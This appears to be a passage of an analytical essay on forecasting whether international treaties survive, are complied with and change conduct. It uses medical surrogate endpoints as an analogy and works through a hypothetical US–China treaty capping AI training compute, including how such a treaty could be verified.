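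A forecaster who cares only about effectiveness doesn't need the joint probability, but must count treaties that were effective before they ended, as the INF Treaty was. The calculation therefore includes both surviving and ended treaties:

P(E) = P(S) × P(E | S) + P(not S) × P(E | not S)

If 27 of the 95 surviving bans changed conduct, and so did three of the five that ended, the rate for all 100 bans is 0.30. Counting only the 27 successes among surviving bans, still out of 100, would give 0.27. The difference is small because few bans end, but it could be large for arms limits, half of which end in the example.

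The main obstacle is a lack of data, because calculating conditional probabilities requires records of all three outcomes for the same treaties. The studies of survival, compliance and effect described earlier mostly covered different agreements, so they give a rate for each outcome but don't show how the outcomes are related. For now, forecasters have to estimate those relationships by judgment, but other people can see and dispute the estimates, which they can't do with assumptions hidden in an average.

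### Can survival stand in for the other outcomes?

The best argument for mixing outcomes is that survival is the only outcome on record for many treaties, and a forecaster who leaves those treaties out may lose the closest precedents. Survival is an imperfect measure, but it may be better than none. Nyarko made a similar choice when he used durability to compare how reliable American agreements were.

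Doctors regularly use surrogate endpoints, which are early or easily measured results that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. A cancer trial may measure tumour size because waiting to see who dies would take years. This can save time and lives, but it has also failed badly.

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress those beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on 1,498 patients, giving 755 of them one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and the rest a placebo. The drugs reduced the irregular heartbeats as intended, but the researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die. *Surrogate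 Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists similar failures, including fluoride treatment, which made bones denser but increased fractures.

Extra heartbeats did predict death among untreated patients, but that wasn't enough to make them a reliable surrogate for it. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* requires evidence that patients with better surrogate results do better, and that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome that matters. For treaties, the second requirement means that whatever makes them last longer should also make them more effective. This can fail when negotiators help an accord last by asking less of its parties.

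#### The condition

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for learning how a proxy relates to an outcome in one dataset and applying that relationship to another. One condition, comparability, is that cases with the same proxy result and background characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets. Another, surrogacy, is that once researchers know the proxy result, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help them predict the outcome.

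Online advertising shows how a forecast can fail when it uses one outcome to predict another. Clicks on informative adverts may be a good predictor of purchases. But if a company switches to clickbait, clicks will rise without any increase in interest, and a prediction based on the old adverts will be much too high. Similarly, an accord can last because it requires nothing, in which case its survival is not evidence that it is effective.

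For treaties, the condition is that survival and effectiveness have the same relationship in every class. Let *a* be the share of surviving agreements that changed conduct, and *b* the share of ended agreements that did. For any class,

effectiveness rate = a × survival rate + b × (1 − survival rate)

If *a* and *b* are the same in every class, a forecaster can measure them in classes where both outcomes are on record and use them to convert survival rates into effectiveness rates in the other classes. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.2, a survival rate of 0.95 becomes an effectiveness rate of 0.58, and a survival rate of 0.50 becomes 0.40. So even when the condition holds, the defence justifies pooling the converted rate of 0.58, not the survival rate of 0.95.

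The condition fails in the invented example. Suppose the forecaster knows both outcomes for arms limits and trade agreements, but only survival for bans. Solving the formula for the two known classes gives an *a* of about 0.76 and a *b* of about 0.34. Applying these values to bans gives a predicted effectiveness rate of 0.74, while the true rate is 0.30. The prediction is closer than the raw survival rate of 0.95, but it is still more than twice the true rate.

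Combined forecasts based on real treaties probably fail in the same way. Gray's "zombie" organizations and the Biological Weapons Convention have both survived without clear evidence that they had an effect. A trade agreement may be more likely to end if it stops being useful, because governments and companies keep paying its costs. If so, survival is better evidence of effect for trade agreements than for weapons bans.

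Medical researchers have found that how well one outcome predicts another can vary between classes of treatment. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) discusses advanced colorectal cancer, for which trials often measure how long patients live without their disease getting worse. In trials of modern chemotherapy, a drug's effect on that measure strongly predicted its effect on how long patients lived. The relationship was weaker when researchers included newer drugs aimed at particular features of a tumour. Papanikos and colleagues developed a model that lets each class of drug have its own relationship and uses evidence from other classes to the extent that they appear similar.

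A proxy that fails in one class of cases may still work in others. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors overreacted to the heart trial by avoiding flecainide for many conditions it had not studied. Similarly, the Biological Weapons Convention is not evidence that a trade agreement's survival is a poor proxy for its effect.

#### Testing a proxy

The most direct way to test a proxy is to use it to predict a known outcome that has been set aside. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme in four parts of California. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside, used the other three places to learn how early employment and earnings related to later employment, and then predicted Riverside's results. Using data from the first six quarters, they came close to the effect measured over nine years. They suggest that researchers build a library of proxies that have passed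 such tests.

Someone studying treaties could do the same by hiding the effectiveness rate for one class at a time and predicting it from survival, as in the example above. If the predictions are close for every class, the forecaster has some reason to trust the proxy for a class with no effectiveness data. But there are only a few broad classes of treaty, so even a good result would be weak evidence. The statistical method in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), which learns the relationship by comparing whole experiments, typically needs far more experiments than there are early measurements.

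Forecasters can improve a proxy by combining several measures, which Athey and colleagues show can reduce bias. For a treaty, these might include whether it is in force and whether the parties still meet, file their reports and pay for inspections. They would help distinguish active treaties from inactive ones that nobody has ended.

The other is to check the proxy against a small sample of the treaties in question. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), an estimate based on a proxy inherits any bias in the model behind it, but researchers can correct the bias using cases where they know the real outcome. If experts studied a random sample of 20 bans and judged that six had changed conduct, the forecaster would learn that a prediction of 0.74 was far too high. The sample would be too small to give a precise rate, but the correction would be much larger than its margin of error.

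#### When the defence holds

Survival is a reasonable proxy when researchers have recorded both outcomes for similar agreements, the new agreement is about as demanding as those, and the forecaster converts the survival rate before pooling it. A new trade agreement between countries that have signed many like it could meet all three conditions. A limit on AI training probably would not, because no past class of treaty is clearly similar enough to use for estimating *a* and *b*.

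A survival rate can also set an upper limit on a forecast. An accord can be legally binding, with every party complying, in its tenth year only if it is still in force, so a ten-year survival rate of 0.50 puts the chance of that outcome at no more than 0.50. The limit does not apply to effectiveness over the whole ten years, because a treaty can change conduct and then end.

If none of this applies, the forecaster can keep bans in the pool and treat their effectiveness rate as unknown. With equal weights, and effectiveness rates of 0.55 for arms limits and 0.70 for trade agreements, the pooled rate is 0.42 if no bans are effective and 0.75 if all of them are. That range is wide, but it contains the correct answer of 0.52. Using the survival rate of 0.95 for bans would give 0.73, close to the top of the range, because it assumes that nearly every ban is effective.

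## Forecasting an AI accord with the three outcomes kept apart

People who propose AI accords often cite earlier treaties as precedents, but they seldom make clear whether each one is evidence about survival, compliance or effectiveness. A forecaster has to work this out before using the precedents.

### What writers on AI take from past treaties

Finke focuses mainly on how agreements end. He compared the exit terms of eight arms control and environmental regimes and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most only explain how a single party can leave. For an AI accord he recommends a term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the accord by two years or let it end. A party could leave on four months' notice, about as long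 as the fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre has taken.

This is evidence about formal survival. Finke also rates each way of ending an accord by the success of its precedents, but he doesn't define success. He cites the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no serious rival remains outside the accord. He can hardly mean compliance, because he also reports that several parties violated the treaty's rules or spirit.

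His notes on the Paris Agreement on climate change show that two outcomes of one treaty can differ widely. Of its 194 parties, only the United States has ever given notice to leave. But only 57 had submitted new national climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the plans were due. A forecaster could therefore take a base rate of 99% from the treaty by counting the parties that never gave notice, or 29% by counting those that had submitted plans.

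*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on compliance. Its five case studies cover nuclear inspections, the START treaties, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on controlling arms exports. Each study describes at least one case of non-compliance. The studies are useful for designing inspections, but they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate because nobody counted how often states complied.

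The cases also involve different kinds of failure. Syria clearly violated the treaty that bans chemical weapons by using them after it joined. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main complaint is that Russia blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods. This made the arrangement less effective, but it didn't break a rule, because members decide by consensus and each can block a change.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspections were crucial to the effectiveness of the nuclear, chemical and START regimes. They do not compare any of these regimes with an estimate of what would have happened without it, so the cases better support the narrower conclusion that inspections help establish whether states comply. The record is mixed even on that point, since an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 and international inspectors confirmed the violation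 afterwards.

The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and some AI research. The accord would have no end date. A party could leave on twelve months' notice if it first gave up or disabled its large clusters of AI chips.

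The draft lists precedents for nearly every article, but most of them show only that an earlier treaty contained a similar clause. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention also has unlimited duration. That is good evidence that governments will accept such a clause, but not that the clause makes a treaty last, and Scher and colleagues note that the INF Treaty had no end date either. They occasionally claim that a treaty had an effect, as when they write that a 1974 treaty capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, but they don't estimate what the two superpowers would have tested without it.

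### What can be observed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026.

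The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from member countries. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

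Nobody can therefore measure the convention's survival or parties' compliance with it yet. It could have begun to have an effect at signature, but the EU's ratification gives a reason to expect little change there. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. The EU can comply on that point without doing anything new, although the negotiations may already have influenced the Act. Norway promised to apply the convention's principles to companies, and Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". Analysts will need a different compliance test for each of the three parties.

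Governments have made less progress on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment to limit the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will continue talks until 2028. There is not yet a treaty whose survival or compliance could be forecast.

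The answer to a public forecasting question about "an AI treaty" can therefore depend on which event the question counts. Suppose a question written in 2024 asked whether there would be a binding AI treaty by the end of 2026. Because of the Council of Europe convention, the answer would be "yes" if signature is enough and "no" if the treaty has to be in force. If the question requires governments to have complied, it can't be answered. Signature and entry into force are easier to check, because official registers publish both dates and nobody has to judge a government's behaviour. But a probability for either event doesn't tell readers how likely the accord is to survive, be complied with or be effective.

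A forecaster first needs the probability that the accord will enter into force. If an accord has a 5% chance of entering into force by 2030, and a 37% chance of changing conduct once it does, the chance of both is a little under 2%. The forecast below assumes that the accord has entered into force.

### Three questions about a limit on training compute

The example is an invented accord between the United States and China. Each country promises that nobody on its territory will train an AI system with more than a fixed amount of compute, meaning the total number of calculations in the training run. The governments are still negotiating the limit. The forecast covers the first five years after the accord enters into force.

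| Outcome | The question resolves "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Formal survival | On the fifth anniversary, the accord is legally in force between both countries. A suspended accord counts as in force. One that has expired or that a new treaty has replaced does not. |
| Compliance | Nobody in either country carried out a training run more than 5% above the limit in force at the time. A named panel decides two years after the period ends. |
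| Effectiveness | In the fifth year, the largest training run in each country used less than a tenth of the compute in the forecast recorded at signature. |

The duration clause could almost determine by itself whether the accord survives. Finke's plan would end the accord after five years unless the parties agreed on how to continue, so a forecast of survival would mostly be about renewal. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that wanted to leave by the fifth anniversary would have to give notice by the fourth.

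Without a written rule on suspension, two forecasters could score the last three years of New START in opposite ways. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, but Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, and the treaty remained in force until 2026. In those three years the treaty survived, but Russia was breaking the inspection rules, and the United States could no longer fully check whether Russia was keeping to the limits.

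For compliance, the criteria refer to the limit "in force at the time" because the limit may change. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the accord's technical body can change it for thirty days in an emergency, and a longer change needs the approval of a council led by the United States and China. The panel waits two years because violations are often discovered late. Reporting duties would need a separate question, so that a late report does not count as an illegal training run.

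The panel judges effectiveness by comparison with the no-accord forecast. Several independent teams should estimate how much compute the largest training run in each country would use each year if there were no accord. They could work from chip orders, construction plans and company budgets. They should use plans that companies made before serious negotiations began, because developers may cut back once they expect a limit. The teams then publish the forecast on the day of signature, so nobody can adjust it later to make the accord look better or worse.

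Suppose the teams' central estimate for the fifth year is 10²⁸ calculations, with a 95% chance that the true figure would be above 2 × 10²⁷. The panel would record an effect only if the largest run used less than 10²⁷, so it would seldom mistake a forecasting error for an effect of the accord.

A recession or a war over Taiwan could also cut training runs. The teams should therefore record in advance how their forecast would change if, for example, chip production fell by half. Otherwise they could credit the accord with a reduction caused by an economic collapse, as people could have credited the Kyoto Protocol with the fall in Russia's emissions after the Soviet economy collapsed.

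### What the reference classes can supply

The next table lists the rates from earlier sections under the outcome each one measures. A cell is empty where there is no usable rate.

| Reference class | In force after five years | Complied | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Senate treaties, typical case | 98% | | |
| American executive agreements, typical case | 92% | | |
| International organizations | 84% to 97% | | |
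| Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | 5 of 5 | | |
| Military alliances, when war tested them | | 50% to 75% | |
| Biological Weapons Convention, all parties, 2025 | | 98% to 99% | |
| Biological Weapons Convention, five permanent members of the Security Council, 2025 | | 60% to 80% | |

The first three survival rates are Nyarko's and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures converted to a five-year horizon. The range for organizations runs from the 1940s to the 1980s, so a forecaster who expects a turbulent decade should use the lower end. The five nuclear treaties are the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, START I, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty and New START. The count leaves out the 1972 interim agreement on missiles, which the parties wrote to last exactly five years. Two more treaties, SALT II and START II, never entered into force, so counting from signature would give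 a survival rate of 5 of 7, or 71%.

The compliance rates need more adjustment, because a compute limit applies every day, not only in wartime, and most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention never wanted the weapons. The five permanent members of the Security Council are a closer match for the United States and China. In 2025 the American government found one of the five, Russia, in violation of the convention, which gives a compliance rate of 80%, or 60% if its concerns about China are correct. But the United States was judging itself and two of its allies, five countries are a very small sample, and the figure covers only one year.

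Even 80% may be too high, because the detection formula lowers it to 60% if American intelligence detects only half of all violations. Both parties to the invented accord must also comply. If each has an 80% chance of complying, and the chances are independent, the chance that both comply is 64%. At 60% each, it is 36%. The chances are probably not independent, since a government that suspects its rival of cheating has more reason to cheat.

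The last column is empty because no study has counted what share of a class of treaties changed conduct by a stated amount. Estimates for single treaties, such as the one for Europe's sulphur agreement, don't give a rate. The forecaster has to judge the chance of an effect directly, mainly from how strict the limit is likely to be.

### Working through the forecast

All the inputs here are invented. The accord has a 0.70 chance of surviving for five years. That is below most of the rates in the table, because AI changes quickly and either government could come to see the limit as a mistake. If it survives, the chance that both countries have complied is 0.60.

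The chance of an effect is 0.65 if the accord survives and both countries comply. It is not higher because the governments might set the limit close to what developers were planning anyway, or raise it later. The chance is 0.25 if the accord survives but somebody breaks the limit, since a developer that cheats may still hold back a good deal to avoid notice. It is still 0.10 if the accord ends, because a late collapse might leave companies too little time to build up to larger runs by the fifth year.

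| What happens | Chance | Chance of effect in that case | Contribution to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives, both comply | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.273 |
| Survives, somebody violates | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.070 |
| Ends | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.373** |

The forecast is 0.70 for survival, 0.42 for survival with compliance, and 0.37 for effect. The chance of all three together is 0.27.

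Raising the survival estimate from 0.70 to 0.90 increases the accord's chance of changing conduct only to 0.45, and even certain survival would increase it only to 0.49. Negotiators who work hard on clauses that make withdrawal difficult can therefore gain less than they might expect. With survival left at 0.70, raising compliance from 0.60 to 0.80 increases the chance of an effect to 0.43, and raising the chance of an effect under a fully obeyed accord from 0.65 to 0.85 increases it to 0.46.

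The inputs also depend on each other, because a stricter limit is harder to keep. Two invented versions of the accord make the point.

| | Loose limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Compliance, if it survives | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Effect, if it survives and both comply | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Effect, if it survives and somebody violates | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Effect, if it ends | 0.05 | 0.10 |
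| **Survival with compliance** | **0.86** | **0.20** |
| **Effect** | **0.05** | **0.35** |

The loose accord is more than four times as likely as the strict one to survive with both parties complying, but the strict one is about seven times as likely to change conduct. Once the governments publish the limit, the forecaster can compare it with the no-accord forecast to see whether the accord is closer to the loose or the strict version. The estimate of 0.65 should then rise or fall substantially.

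The compliance forecast needs one more adjustment before scoring, because the panel may miss violations. The 0.60 is the chance that both countries actually comply. If the panel has a 50% chance of learning of a violation and makes no false accusations, it will find compliance in 80% of surviving accords. A forecaster who believes the true chance is 0.60 should therefore enter 0.80 on the public question and publish both numbers. Hidden training runs can also distort the effectiveness question, because the panel can compare the forecast only with the largest run it knows of.

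### Why the outcomes could come apart for AI

A compute limit can last and be obeyed while the AI systems it allows become much more capable, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if governments set the limit at a hundredth of the compute used to train the best system at the time, developers could match that system within the limit after a little over four years.

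The accord would still have changed conduct, since without it developers would have had both the better methods and far more compute. The effectiveness question would therefore resolve "yes." But the accord would disappoint someone who wanted it to stop AI from reaching a dangerous level. That person would need a separate question about capability, with its own no-accord forecast, alongside the unchanged question about compute. A compute limit might also lead companies to work harder on efficient methods, and capability would then grow faster than the past trend implies.

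The governments could respond by lowering the limit each year. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts at 10²⁴ calculations, which between 50 and 100 systems had exceeded by mid-2025. To hold capability steady against the same trend, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitored facilities. Such a cluster can do 10²² calculations in about a week, so it could exceed the lowered limit in about three days. The limit would then be nearly impossible to verify, because watching large data centres would no longer be enough.

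That is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training. The ban would make the accord deeper, but violations of it would be much harder to detect than an illegal training run, which currently takes thousands of specialized chips. They propose interviewing researchers, placing auditors inside some organizations and protecting whistleblowers. They concede that a small project might involve only a few people with ordinary computers.

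Suppose the two countries have a 60% chance of complying with each of two rules, a compute limit and a research ban. If monitors have an 80% chance of discovering a breach of the compute limit and a 20% chance of discovering a breach of the research ban, the recorded compliance rate will be 68% for the limit and 92% for the ban. The ban would appear more successful even though the actual chance of compliance is the same for both.

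A suspicious government might not be able to get inspectors into an undeclared site. The draft requires the council's consensus for a short-notice inspection, and both the United States and China sit on the council. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this with constant monitoring at declared sites and independent intelligence work by both countries.

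Better verification hardware could raise the probability of detecting violations. Chips might transmit data about their activity, or inspectors might limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished system does. Scher and colleagues warn that current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners evade remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to be on site at first.

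Such hardware could improve compliance and still make the accord less likely to survive, because discovering a violation gives the other side a reason to leave, as happened with the INF Treaty. Suppose it raises the detection probability from 50% to 90% and compliance from 0.60 to 0.80, but lowers survival from 0.70 to 0.60. The chance of survival with compliance rises from 0.42 to 0.48, and the chance of an effect stays at about 0.38. The share of surviving accords that the panel finds compliant rises only from 80% to 82%, although true compliance rises by 20 points. Someone who looked only at the survival forecast would conclude that the hardware had made things worse.

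Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches would make cheating and withdrawal less attractive, but a government that used one in a dispute could end the accord in a day.

### Are three thin estimates worse than one rough one?

A sceptic could object that this method replaces one guess with five. None of the five inputs rests on a close precedent, and two decimal places make them look better founded than they are. Small errors in the same direction also add up. If survival is between 0.50 and 0.85, compliance between 0.40 and 0.80, and the chance that a fully obeyed accord has an effect between 0.40 and 0.85, the overall chance of an effect could range from 0.21 to 0.64. An experienced diplomat who answered "about one in three" might do just as well and would take less time.

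The objection is right about accuracy, because splitting a forecast into steps adds no evidence. If the diplomat is answering the effectiveness question under its resolution criteria, "about one in three" is a good forecast. It may be better than the chain's, because the diplomat may know things the five inputs leave out.

But this justifies a rough estimate of one outcome, not an average of survival, compliance and effectiveness rates. The diplomat still has to decide which outcome to forecast. A company that needs to know whether the rules will still bind it in five years should ask about survival, while a government that hopes to slow its rival's training runs should ask about effectiveness. If the government trusts a direct estimate of effectiveness, it can ignore the other two outcomes.

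The chain is most useful as a check on that estimate. Suppose the diplomat puts the chance of an effect at 0.60. Even if the accord were certain to survive, the chain would give only 0.49 with the other inputs unchanged, so the diplomat must expect better compliance, a stricter limit, or more restraint from countries that cheat. Colleagues can then debate that expectation. If the diplomat has no view on these factors, the range from 0.21 to 0.64 reflects the uncertainty better than any single number.

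Separate forecasts can also show which belief was wrong. If the accord survives and both countries comply, but their training runs are as large as the teams had predicted they would be without it, the forecaster learns that the limit was too loose. Someone who had made only a single forecast, a 0.37 chance that the accord would have an effect, would learn that it had none, but not why.
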